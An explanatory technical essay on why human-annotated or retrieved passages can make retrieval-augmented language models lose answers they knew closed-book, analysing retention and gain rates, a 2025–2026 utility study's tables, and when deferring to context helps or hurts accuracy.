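# Why relevant passages can make a retrieval-augmented language model answer worse

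## How a model answers with and without a passage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives each question together with passages of text from a collection such as Wikipedia or a company's manuals. The passages supply facts that the model never learned or learned badly, and on average they help a great deal. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on multi-step chemistry questions. The models averaged 37% accuracy with no text and 69% with the passages that held the answers. Despite this average gain, a model can answer some questions correctly by itself but wrongly when given a relevant passage.

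*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) includes several real examples from OpenAI's GPT-3. One question asked who produced the film *The Faculty*. Without a passage, GPT-3 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez. With a Wikipedia passage about the film in the prompt, it named only Avellan. The answer key lists only Rodriguez, so the first answer counts as right and the second as wrong.

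The passage is about the right film, but as printed it names the writer, the director (Rodriguez) and an actor, and no producer. Avellan's name does not appear in it, so GPT-3 cannot have copied the error from the passage. A more generous answer key might also have accepted her. In a clearer printed case, GPT-3 correctly gave Michael Shelley's occupation as singer-songwriter, but when the prompt included an accurate passage about a mathematician of the same name, it switched to the passage's answer, applied mathematician.

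### From a collection of texts to an answer

The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). In it, Lewis, Perez and colleagues connected a trained model to a separate store of text that people can inspect and replace, and fine-tuned the model to use it. Many later systems skip this training and place the retrieved text in the prompt.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a typical system of the later kind. They split a copy of Wikipedia with 6 million articles into 20 million short passages, dividing each article at its blank lines. They tested two retrievers, programs that search the collection and rank passages for each question. BM25 scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. The other, a "dense" retriever, turns the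 question and every passage into lists of numbers and ranks passages by how closely their lists point in the same direction as the question's. Both methods measure similarity to the question without checking whether a passage is true or concerns the right Michael Shelley.

The system next joins the top-ranked passages to the question in a single prompt. Cao and colleagues used between 5 and 100 passages, while Mallen and colleagues used only one. The prompt also includes an instruction, which varies between studies. In *Assessing "Implicit" Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024), the instruction without a passage is to answer in fewer than ten words. With a passage, the prompt adds that the text may not help and that the model should use its own knowledge in that case. The basic prompt in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) describes the model as an assistant that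 answers from the provided context, and its opening instruction does not mention using the model's own knowledge if the context doesn't help. Comparing answers with and without a passage therefore often involves changing the instruction as well as the text, and part of any difference in the answers may come from the instruction.

Finally the model produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, give the general formula. For a question q, a passage d fetched once, and an answer made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, it reduces to:

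- without the passage: P(answer) = ∏ p(xᵢ | q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)
- with the passage: P(answer) = ∏ p(xᵢ | d, q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. The function p, which depends on the model's trained weights, is the same in both lines, and only the text to the right of the bar differs. This procedure doesn't require the model to look up a stored fact, compare it with the passage and choose between them. Saying that a model "preferred the passage" means that the passage made one answer more probable than another. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can compare the two sources in words, but they generate those words by the same token-by-token process.

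### What the model knows and what people marked

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone. The usual test is a closed-book question, which is asked without a passage. The closed-book questions a model answers correctly are its known questions, and the rest are its unknown questions.

It matters which questions a model answers correctly without a passage, because an error isn't evidence of a passage's influence if the model would have made it anyway. The number of these questions varies greatly between models. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 sampled questions correctly by itself and Llama 3.1 answered 49. Harm on such questions is therefore measured on a different set for each model, which makes rankings of models less reliable than they appear.

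A single correct answer is also weak evidence that a model knows a fact. Mallen and colleagues found that models can guess some facts from surface clues, such as a nationality from the form of a name, and often give the most common answer when few are possible, such as red for a color. When a passage leads the model to replace a lucky guess with a wrong answer, measured accuracy falls even though the model had little knowledge of the fact.

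A human-annotated passage, often called a gold passage, is one that people marked as relevant evidence for a question. *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses three datasets with such passages. Each question has an average of 3.0 marked passages in Natural Questions (real Google searches), 2.4 in TriviaQA (trivia questions), and 1.1 in a set drawn from MS MARCO (questions from Bing). Researchers also use "gold" more loosely. Astaraki and colleagues use it for the paragraphs that served as the source of the questions, which therefore contain the information needed to answer them, whether or not a person ever marked them.

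A knowledge conflict occurs when the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge give different answers. Context faithfulness is the degree to which an answer follows the supplied text, whether or not the text is true. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a question that the model answered correctly closed-book, with *Tomb Raider*, and edited the supporting passage so that it pointed to *Uncharted*. When instructed to treat documents as the main source of truth, the model answered *Uncharted*, which was wrong but completely faithful to the passage. In the *Faculty* example, by contrast, the passage names no producer, so it doesn't conflict with what the model knows about who produced the film, and the model's answer is hardly faithful to the text because it appears nowhere in it. A change from a right answer to a wrong one therefore doesn't prove by itself that the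 model followed the text.

### Relevant, sufficient and useful passages

A passage is relevant if it is on the topic of the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that even gold passages vary in how much they reveal about the answer. They propose a stricter condition, that text is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. In one of their examples, the question is what country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

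The answer in a sufficient text only has to be "plausible". Joren and colleagues deliberately allow it to be false, partly because a working system has no answer key to check against. The edited *Tomb Raider* passage is therefore both relevant and sufficient, even though it misleads. A passage can also contain the right words without being sufficient, as the one on *The Faculty* does when it names Robert Rodriguez only as director.

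A passage's utility depends on the model as well as on the text. Zhang and colleagues call a passage useful for a particular model if it raises the model's accuracy. Even a flawless passage has no utility if the model already answers the question correctly without it. An off-topic passage can also help by accident. Mallen and colleagues asked GPT-3 what country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. Without a passage, GPT-3 said France. The retriever then fetched a biography of an American basketball player named Pierre, and with that passage GPT-3 correctly answered the United States.

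### Four outcomes of adding a passage

When a passage is added to the prompt, a right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong. Mallen and colleagues counted all four outcomes for GPT-3 on PopQA, their set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works, adding only the top-ranked passage to each prompt.

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
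|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | 24% | 10% |
| **Wrong without it** | 17% | 49% |

Two rates summarize the table. The retention rate, r, is the share of known questions the model still answers correctly with a passage, which is 24 out of 34, or about 71%. The gain rate, g, is the share of unknown questions it answers correctly with a passage, which is 17 out of 66, or about 26%. If k is the model's closed-book accuracy, its accuracy with passages is k·r + (1 − k)·g. Here that gives 41%, up from 34%, even though GPT-3 lost almost three in ten of the answers it had right without passages.

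The measured harm depends on which questions are counted. Cao and colleagues report a "no-degradation rate", the share of all trials in which the answer with retrieved text is at least as good as the answer without it. On the GPT-3 figures, that rate would be 90%, because it counts every question that GPT-3 got wrong by itself as not degraded. The retention rate, which counts only the questions that GPT-3 got right by itself, is 71% for the same answers.

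Most of the losses in the table came from poor retrieval. Only 14% of the passages for questions that went from right to wrong contained an accepted answer, compared with 42% across the whole set. Mallen and colleagues give this share for each cell, so retention can be calculated separately for passages with and without an accepted answer. GPT-3 kept about 93% of its known answers when the passage contained an accepted answer, and about a third when it did not. For relevant passages, the loss of the other 7% still needs explaining. *The Faculty* is one of these cases, because its passage happens to include Rodriguez's name. GPT-3 is an old model and the figures are based on word matching, so they should not be assumed to hold exactly for current systems.

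### Two opposite complaints

Some researchers complain that models follow supplied text too readily. Zhou and colleagues planted false answers in passages and tested fifteen systems on questions each had answered correctly without a passage. On trivia questions of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer about 20% of the time when it was instructed to rank documents above its own knowledge, and about 8% of the time when it was allowed to overrule the documents.

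Models can also ignore the text. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models often disregard a passage that conflicts with what they learned in training. Sometimes they are right to do so. In *IRB* (2026), a set of automatically generated factual tests, models that had the right answer mostly kept to it when retrieval went wrong.

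Both complaints can be true of the same model, because one concerns questions it knows and the other concerns questions it doesn't. *HealthContradict* (2025), a study of conflicting medical information, measures both on the same models. Its rate of "vulnerability to misleading context" is the share of known questions that a model gets wrong after an incorrect passage, which is 1 − r for such passages. Its "over-reliance on parametric knowledge" is the share of unknown questions that a model still gets wrong after a correct passage, or 1 − g. GPT-3 had similar problems on PopQA. It abandoned about two thirds of its known answers when the passage lacked an accepted answer, and it still missed about a quarter of its unknown questions when the passage contained one.

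The task also matters, because a model that relies heavily on its prompt does well at reporting what a document states but badly at stating what is true. In *Task Matters* (2025), models relied more on passages that explained why they contradicted the models' knowledge, and this hurt performance on tasks that required that knowledge. Augenstein's group found that models tended to follow the text when checking claims, where conflicts were common, and relied more on parametric knowledge for common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer. The group also found that tests with invented passages overstate the effect of knowledge conflicts, which are rare in real retrieved text.

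## Comparisons of human-annotated passages with no passage

On PopQA, most of GPT-3's losses came from retrieved passages that lacked an accepted answer. To test whether relevant passages also cause losses, researchers need to ask each question with and without passages that people have marked as evidence. Zhang and colleagues did this with four models. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they stated that relevant passages made answers worse. They kept only a much narrower form of that claim in two later versions, from January 2026 and from the CIKM conference in November 2026.

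### Models, questions and scoring

The four models are Meta's Llama 3.1-8B and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, where 8B means 8 billion trained weights. All are small by current standards. The Qwen models ran with their optional reasoning mode off. All four models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt gives practically the same answer.

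The questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the set drawn from MS MARCO. In all three, a single passage can contain everything needed to answer a question. Zhang and colleagues left multi-step questions out of this comparison because answering them requires combining evidence from several documents.

The study defines the utility of a passage d for a model L on a question q as:

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

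Here L(q, d) is the model's response with the passage and L(q, ∅) is its response without one. Acc is 1 if the response contains any accepted answer, ignoring minor formatting differences, and 0 otherwise. Utility can therefore be 1, 0 or −1, and the study counts a passage as useful only if its utility is 1. On a known question, the model already answers correctly without a passage, so utility can only be 0 or −1 and no passage counts as useful.

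In the main comparison, each model answered each question separately with three sets of passages: all the human-annotated passages at once, the top 20 passages from a dense retriever called BGE-M3, and the model's "own useful passages". Zhang and colleagues chose the last set by testing the retrieved and human-annotated passages one at a time and keeping those with a utility of 1 for that model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

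| Questions | Model | No passage | 20 retrieved | Human-annotated | Own useful passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1-8B | 36.24 | 58.12 | 70.46 | 80.30 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 24.71 | 58.41 | 67.32 | 78.60 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 30.38 | 60.73 | 71.55 | 80.68 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 34.54 | 64.08 | 73.60 | 82.16 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1-8B | 75.52 | 88.30 | 90.67 | 97.01 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 59.19 | 87.61 | 88.04 | 95.84 |
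| | Qwen3-14B | 68.18 | 89.83 | 91.25 | 97.20 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 71.26 | 90.41 | 91.42 | 97.18 |
| MS MARCO | Llama 3.1-8B | 19.13 | 40.45 | 60.33 | 67.61 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 17.47 | 42.76 | 64.86 | 71.21 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 20.69 | 45.14 | 70.37 | 76.24 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 20.82 | 47.64 | 70.65 | 75.46 |

Human-annotated passages raised accuracy in all twelve rows. The smallest gain was 15 points, for Llama on TriviaQA, where it already answered three quarters of the questions correctly without a passage. The largest was 50 points, for Qwen3-32B on MS MARCO.

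Adding the 20 retrieved passages to a prompt that already contained the human-annotated ones lowered accuracy in ten of the twelve rows. Qwen3-14B dropped from 70% to 47% on MS MARCO. On TriviaQA the extra passages made little difference, and two of the Qwen models improved slightly with them.

### The claim that passages lowered accuracy

According to the October 2025 version, accuracy with human-annotated passages "degrades compared to the no-passage condition", possibly because models favor supplied passages over their own knowledge. A drop in accuracy across all questions would contradict the main table. The claim makes sense only for known questions, which the accompanying figure shows separately from unknown ones.

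The next table gives the retention rates (r) and gain rates (g) from that figure. The last two columns convert them into shares of all questions, where k is closed-book accuracy. "Lost" is the share that went from right to wrong, k(1 − r), and "Gained" is the share that went from wrong to right, (1 − k)g.

| Questions | Model | Retention rate r (%) | Gain rate g (%) | Lost (% of all) | Gained (% of all) |
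|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1-8B | 92.22 | 58.10 | 2.8 | 37.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 91.30 | 59.36 | 2.1 | 44.7 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 94.08 | 61.72 | 1.8 | 43.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 92.04 | 63.87 | 2.7 | 41.8 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1-8B | 96.27 | 73.40 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 96.50 | 75.77 | 2.1 | 30.9 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 97.35 | 78.18 | 1.8 | 24.9 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 96.91 | 77.79 | 2.2 | 22.4 |
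| MS MARCO | Llama 3.1-8B | 87.25 | 53.96 | 2.4 | 43.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 86.40 | 60.30 | 2.4 | 49.8 |
| | Qwen3-14B | 91.69 | 64.80 | 1.7 | 51.4 |
| | Qwen3-32B | 94.14 | 64.47 | 1.2 | 51.0 |

The models lost between 3% and 14% of their known answers. These losses come to between 1% and 3% of all questions in every row, because the models knew fewer answers on the datasets where they lost a larger share. The models gained at least six answers for each one they lost, and Qwen3-32B gained about 42 for each one on MS MARCO.

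The January and CIKM versions limit the claim to known questions and call the loss slight and occasional. They also drop the suggestion that models favor passages over their own knowledge. The narrower claim fits the figures much better, but even a consistent loss on known questions doesn't show that the passages did harm.

### Why known questions can only lose

By definition, a model's score starts at about 100% on known questions and at zero on unknown ones. A change to the prompt can therefore only lower the score on known questions and raise the score on unknown ones. Some answers depend on small details of the prompt, so both scores would move even if the change carried no information. This is regression to the mean, which is also why the students with the best marks on one test tend to do a little worse on the next.

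The size of the effect depends on how many answers are unstable. Let aᵢ be the chance that the model gives an accepted answer to question i across prompts that differ only in uninformative ways, such as their wording. Suppose one such prompt decides which questions count as known, and another, with independent results for each question, tests them again. The expected rates are then:

- retention: r₀ = average of aᵢ² / average of aᵢ
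- gain: g₀ = average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) / (1 − average of aᵢ)

Retention is 100% only if every aᵢ is either 0 or 1, meaning that no answer depends on the wording.

Suppose a model always answers 30 out of 100 questions correctly, always misses 60, and has an even chance on the other 10. On the first prompt it gets about 35 right, and these become its known questions. On the second it gets the same 30 right, along with about half of the other 5 known questions. It keeps about 32.5 of 35, or 93%. It also gets about 2.5 of the questions it missed the first time, so its overall accuracy is still about 35%. Its retention rate is almost the same as Llama's 92% on Natural Questions, even though nothing harmed the model. Llama lost 2.8% of all questions there, which is what rewording alone would produce if Llama had an even chance on about 11% of them.

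This doesn't prove that rewording caused Llama's losses. A relevant passage should help with many of the unstable questions, which would push retention above r₀. A retention rate of 92% would mean that the passages protected Llama's known answers if r₀ were 90%, but that they did considerable harm if r₀ were 99%.

The missing control is a second closed-book test. Researchers could ask the known questions again with a reworded prompt, or with neutral text about as long as the passages, and use the result as r₀. The effect of the passages on known questions would then be r − r₀. They could instead ask each question in several wordings at the start and count it as known only if the model answered correctly every time, which would remove most of the lucky answers before the passages are added.

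Overall accuracy doesn't have this problem. The losses among known questions cancel the gains among unknown ones, so k·r₀ + (1 − k)·g₀ equals k in the formulas above. Llama's 34-point improvement on Natural Questions therefore doesn't need the correction that its retention and gain rates need.

### The same known questions with different passages

Some of the study's other results compare different passages on the same known questions, which avoids much of the selection effect. Retention starts at 100% for every set of passages, so differences between sets must come mostly from the passages. The table shows Llama's retention on Natural Questions with five sets.

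| Passages in the prompt | Known questions still right (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 that received the most attention from the model | 74.03 |
| 5 ranked highest by the retriever | 81.03 |
| 5 ranked highest by the model when asked to judge usefulness | 84.05 |
| 20 ranked highest by the retriever | 85.41 |
| Human-annotated (3 on average) | 92.22 |

The "attention" in the first row refers to internal weights that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Ranking passages by these weights worked worse than leaving them in the retriever's order. With five passages each time, the choice of passages changed retention by 10 points.

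Longer prompts don't explain the losses either, since Llama kept more of its known answers with 20 retrieved passages than with 5. One likely reason is that a longer list is more likely to include a passage with the answer. Qwen3-8B showed the same order on all three datasets, keeping the fewest known answers with 5 retrieved passages, more with 20, and the most with human-annotated passages.

These comparisons are good evidence that poorly chosen passages make models lose answers they would otherwise have kept. They don't show whether human-annotated passages do any harm, because models kept their answers most often with those passages and there is no neutral text to compare them with.

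They also leave open why an answer changed, because the scores record only whether an accepted answer appeared. The October version's explanation holds only if the model knew the answer and abandoned it for something in the passage. But a model might also abandon a lucky guess, misread the passage, or give a correct answer that the scoring rejects. A model that deferred fully to the text would err only where the marked passages did not give an accepted answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare each wrong answer with the passage and with the model's earlier answer.

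### When losses would outweigh gains

Passages lower overall accuracy only if they cost more right answers than they add:

k(1 − r) > (1 − k)g

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, passages could not have lowered the overall accuracy of any of the four models, even if the model had lost every answer it knew. Llama, for example, knew the answers to 36.2% of Natural Questions without passages and gained another 37.0% with them. The margin was smaller on TriviaQA because the models knew more. Llama would have had to lose 24% of its known answers there for passages to lower its accuracy, and it lost under 4%.

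The share of known answers a model can lose without becoming worse overall shrinks quickly as closed-book accuracy rises. If a model knows 90% of the answers and passages let it answer 60% of the rest, it gains 6 right answers per 100 questions. It then does worse overall if passages make it lose more than 6 of the 90 answers it knew, or 6.7%. At a closed-book accuracy of 95%, with the same 60% gain, the limit is 3.2%. Six of the twelve retention rates in the study imply losses above 6.7%, and ten imply losses above 3.2%.

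Solving the condition for k gives the closed-book accuracy above which passages start to hurt:

k* = g / (1 − r + g)

With the study's rates, this threshold ranges from 81% for Llama on MS MARCO to 97% for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. These figures are rough, because a model with that many known answers would probably have different rates. Its known answers might be more stable, which would raise both r and the threshold. The remaining unknown questions might also have the worst passages, which would lower g and therefore the threshold.

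The value of k also depends on which questions users ask. If most are about well-known facts, a system can be above the threshold even if its model does badly on a benchmark of obscure facts. For such a system, a loss that looks trivial next to a 34-point average gain could be most of retrieval's effect.

### Passages that a model finds hard to predict

Zhang and colleagues also offer an explanation based on how well a model can read a passage. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of n tokens it is:

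perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

Human-annotated passages that were useful to a model had lower perplexity than those that weren't. The difference was clearest on Natural Questions and less distinct on MS MARCO, where most of the passages compared were useful, leaving few in the other group. When the question and passage were measured together, the useful pairs had lower perplexity on all three datasets. Within a model family, more accurate models also had lower perplexity. The hypothesis is that a model gets little from evidence it predicts poorly, even if a person would find that evidence clear.

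This comparison includes only questions for which the model had at least one useful passage, and under the utility formula these are all unknown questions. Perplexity might therefore help explain why a model fails to get an answer from a good passage, which would lower g. It gives no direct evidence about why a model drops an answer it would have given without the passage, which lowers r.

The link could also have other causes. A model predicts text more easily when its training data covered the subject, so low perplexity may indicate that the training data already contained part of the answer. Some passages, such as fragments of tables or lists, may be hard to predict and also contain little information. Zhang and colleagues compared existing passages without changing them, so their result is a correlation. A stronger test would be to rewrite each passage in more predictable language, keep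 every fact, and measure whether the model's answers improve.

Much of the gap between the passages people marked and those that helped a model arises because the model already knew the answer. On TriviaQA, an average of only 0.33 of the 2.4 marked passages per question were useful to Llama. Llama already knew 76% of the answers, and on those questions no passage could count as useful. If the remaining questions had a typical number of marked passages, about 1.3 of the 2.4 were useful on each. The same calculation gives a little over half for the other models on TriviaQA, and about a third for all four on Natural Questions. Even when a model doesn't know the answer, then, many marked passages don't produce a right answer on their own, perhaps partly because the model doesn't understand them.

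### Why useful passages transfer poorly

Zhang and colleagues next gave each model the passages that had proved useful to the others. They found that each model did best with its own and usually did better with human-annotated passages than with another model's. The results for TriviaQA, in percent correct, are:

| Model answering | Llama's passages | Qwen3-8B's | Qwen3-14B's | Qwen3-32B's | Human-annotated |
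|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.01 | 91.14 | 90.05 | 88.71 | 90.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.60 | 95.84 | 81.77 | 78.99 | 88.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.13 | 91.38 | 97.20 | 87.50 | 91.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.11 | 91.58 | 90.74 | 97.18 | 91.42 |

The paper concludes that usefulness depends on the model, because models differ in what they know and how well they understand a text. The definition of a useful passage explains much of this pattern. Under that definition, Llama has no useful passages for the 76% of TriviaQA questions it already knows. Qwen3-8B, when given Llama's passages, therefore gets no passage for any of those questions, including the ones it doesn't know itself. This means Llama's passages could raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy by at most 24 points, and they raised it by 15. Human-annotated passages, which don't depend on what Llama knows, raised it by 29.

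Qwen3-8B answers the fewest TriviaQA questions correctly without a passage, so the passages useful to it cover the most questions. They also transfer best to the other three models, which all did slightly better with them than with human-annotated passages.

The number of useful passages per question also depends on how many questions the model cannot answer without a passage. On TriviaQA, Llama averages 1.55 useful passages per question and Qwen3-8B averages 2.58, but both average 6.3 when only each model's unknown questions are counted. On Natural Questions, the four models range from 1.92 to 2.28 per question overall, and from 3.0 to 3.2 per unknown question. When a model doesn't know an answer, the number of passages that can supply it is nearly the same for all four models, although the passages themselves may differ.

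Comprehension could still matter, because a model also has no useful passages for a question if it failed with every candidate, and a stronger model might have succeeded with one of them. On MS MARCO, Llama answered only 68% of questions correctly even with its own useful passages. Qwen3-32B scored 59% with Llama's passages and 71% with human-annotated ones, and part of that difference may come from evidence that Qwen3-32B could use and Llama couldn't. To separate knowledge from comprehension, researchers would have to repeat the exchange using only questions that both models get wrong without passages.

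The lead of a model's own useful passages over human-annotated ones also needs careful reading, because the study chose these passages by checking which ones led to an accepted answer, so lucky successes count in their favor. On known questions, which the model already answers correctly without passages, no passage is added to the prompt, so the model presumably gives the same correct answer again. This alone would account for 2.8 of the 6.3 points by which Llama's own passages beat human-annotated ones on TriviaQA. A working system could not choose passages this way because it would need the correct answers in advance, so Zhang and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. They also judged that about 90% of the useful passages would help anyone with the question, and that annotators had probably never seen them.

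Other work also suggests that human relevance is an imperfect guide to what helps a model. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) finds that standard measures of retrieval quality don't accurately predict whether a model will answer correctly. These measures score an irrelevant passage as zero even if it misleads the model. They also assume that a model's attention declines down a list the way a person's does. The paper proposes a score that subtracts points for distracting passages and accounts for how position affects a model's use of a passage. In tests with six models and five datasets, this score improved the correlation with answer accuracy by up to 36%.

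### Failure to reject unneeded passages

If a model could recognize when it didn't need a passage, it could ignore the passage and keep the answer it already knew. The October version tests whether models can do this by giving them the retrieved passages and asking them to select the useful ones. The instructions said that a useful passage must help answer the question and contain information the model didn't already have. When no passage was useful, the correct response was to select none.

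On Natural Questions, the models correctly rejected every passage only 0.15% to 9.98% of the time, depending on the model and the method. They did worst when they were given all the passages together and had to choose among them. Judging passages one at a time usually worked better, and the best result came from Qwen3-32B when it judged each passage alongside a provisional answer.

The test is very strict because a model that judges 20 passages separately must reject all 20 to pass a question. If mistakes were independent, a model that correctly rejected 89% of individual passages would pass only about 10% of questions. Many of the "useless" passages also contain the right answer to a question the model can already answer without them, so selecting one may do no harm. The low scores are better evidence that models fail to account for what they can already answer than that they can't recognize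 a bad passage. The CIKM version scores selection only on questions with at least one useful passage.

Rejecting more passages also has a drawback. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, Qwen3-8B kept 70.6% of its known answers when it used all 20 retrieved passages, and 78.3% when it first discarded those it classified as useless. But its gain rate on unknown questions fell from 23.7% to 17.4%, because it had also discarded evidence it needed. On Natural Questions, the same procedure lowered both rates slightly.

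The passages the models selected weren't closely matched to the information they lacked either. Weaker models often answered better with passages that a stronger model had selected than with their own choices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly pick passages that would help any model and are poor at identifying what information a particular model lacks.

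## Theory of when following a passage lowers accuracy

A model that follows passages can get some questions wrong that it would have answered correctly from memory, and still have no better policy available. In a hypothetical example, suppose a model's closed-book answer is right with probability m and a passage leads to the right answer with probability c. Suppose the two are independent, so passages are equally good on known and unknown questions. Always following the passage gives an accuracy of c, and always relying on memory gives an accuracy of m, so following the passage is better whenever c is greater than m.

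With m = 0.4 and c = 0.9, always following the passage produces these outcomes:

| | Right with the passage | Wrong with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without it** | mc = 36% | m(1 − c) = 4% |
| **Wrong without it** | (1 − m)c = 54% | (1 − m)(1 − c) = 6% |

The model loses a tenth of its known answers (the share 1 − c), but its accuracy rises from 40% to 90%. Losing known answers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model follows supplied text more than it should.

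Accuracy would be 90% with or without the assumption of independence, but retention would change. It would drop to 75% if every bad passage fell on a known question and would be 100% if every bad passage fell on an unknown one.

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models in more than ten million trials in which a tool or other outside source proposed an answer. They found that the same evidence helped weaker models and harmed stronger ones, as comparing c with m would predict.

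### What a model needs to know to do better

A model that always chose the correct source when there was one would score 94% in the example, because it would fail only when both sources were wrong. This gain of 4 points over always following the passage equals m(1 − c). To gain any of those points, the model needs some sign of when its memory is more reliable than the passage.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction for people who get advice from an AI system. Without information about individual cases, a rational person does best by always using the source that is right more often. With that information, the person can choose a source for each case, and the improvement is the value of judging case by case. By analogy, always following the passage is the best policy in the example if the model can't tell its reliable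 memories from its unreliable ones. If it can, the same policy loses up to 4 points. A retention rate isn't enough to determine whether the model can tell them apart.

The framework also explains why counting bad decisions can be misleading. Suppose the model in the example follows the passage on a random 95% of questions and uses its memory on the rest, which gives it an accuracy of 87.5%. On 3.8% of questions it follows a wrong passage although its memory was right, and on 2.7% it ignores a right passage although its memory was wrong. Most of its avoidable errors look like over-reliance on context, yet it would do better by always following the passage. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in studies of human decisions. Some teams of a person and an AI system did worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance on the AI, but most of their losses came from accepting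 wrong advice.

A model should override a passage only when its memory is more likely to be right than the passage is. If the passage has a 90% chance of being right (c = 0.9), a model that is 80% sure of its own answer should still follow the passage. If the model could identify 30 questions in every 100 on which its memory was right 95% of the time, using memory for those would raise its overall accuracy only from 90% to 91.5%.

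Selection can raise accuracy much more when passages are often wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, tested each question once with a correct context and once with an incorrect one, so c was effectively 0.5. The highest possible accuracy on such a test is (1 + m)/2, which for m = 0.4 is 70%, 20 points above always following the context. Prompting GPT-4o to weigh the context against its own knowledge raised its accuracy by up to 24 points over simply adding the context to the prompt. Human-annotated passages are wrong far less often, so selection can improve accuracy much less on them.

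### A test for full deference

A model that always follows the passage should be equally accurate on known and unknown questions, provided the passages are equally good for both. Its retention rate and gain rate should both equal c.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, retention was 19 to 34 points higher than gain in all twelve comparisons. Either the models didn't always follow the passages, or the passages worked less well on questions whose answers the models didn't know.

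One possible explanation is partial use of memory. Suppose a model follows the passage with probability f and otherwise gives its closed-book answer. Then:

- retention: r = fc + (1 − f)
- gain: g = fc

The difference between the two rates is 1 − f. For Llama on Natural Questions, where r was 92% and g was 58%, this gives f ≈ 0.66 and c ≈ 0.88. On this reading, Llama ignored the passages on about a third of the questions and would have scored 88% instead of 70% by always following them. The October 2025 version of the paper attributed the losses to too much reliance on passages, but under this reading Llama relied on them too little. This is only one possible reading, because f and c can be chosen to fit any pair of rates in which retention is higher than gain.

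The unknown questions may also be harder. A model can answer a question wrongly both with and without a passage if the question is ambiguous or its answer key accepts only an unusual form of the answer. Even a model that followed every passage would then have a higher retention rate than gain rate.

Passages may also be worse for questions the model can't answer from memory. Subjects that were rare in the training data may have fewer clear passages about them, and the model may read those passages less accurately. Memory can also help with reading, since a model that can already recall an answer may locate it more easily in a long passage.

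*ClashEval* (2024) provides more direct evidence against full deference to the context. The six models it tested gave the supplied context's answer in 79% to 90% of cases where only the context was right, and in 31% to 63% of cases where only their own answer was right. A model that always followed the context would give the context's answer equally often in both cases. The wrong contexts were artificially altered, however, so these rates don't show how much models rely on memory when the passages are genuine.

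To separate the explanations, researchers could give two models the same question and passage when only one model can answer correctly without the passage. Question difficulty and passage quality would then be the same for both. The comparison would need to include some questions that only the first model can answer unaided and some that only the second can, because a model that can answer more questions unaided may also use passages better.

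### How memory and evidence can combine

A model can also give some weight to both sources at once. Kawada and Kellis propose a formula for how evidence changes the odds of the answer it supports, meaning that answer's probability divided by the probability of a rival:

ln(final odds) = w × ln(odds before the evidence) + tilt

The tilt is how much the evidence shifts the model toward the answer it supports, and w is the weight on the model's prior. A model that followed the rules of probability exactly would have w = 1. On arithmetic questions, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

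Suppose a model initially assigns its own answer nine times the probability of the passage's answer, and reading the passage triples the odds of that answer. If the model's memory has a weight of 1, the model's own answer stays ahead by 3 to 1. If its memory has too little weight, such as 0.4, the original lead shrinks from 9 to about 2.4, and the passage's answer wins.

A low weight isn't always a fault, because the comparison assumes the model's original probabilities are accurate. Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 90%. If there are two possible answers, a weight of about 0.39 would correct this overconfidence. To tell over-reliance from a useful correction, researchers also need to check how well the model's closed-book confidence matches its accuracy.

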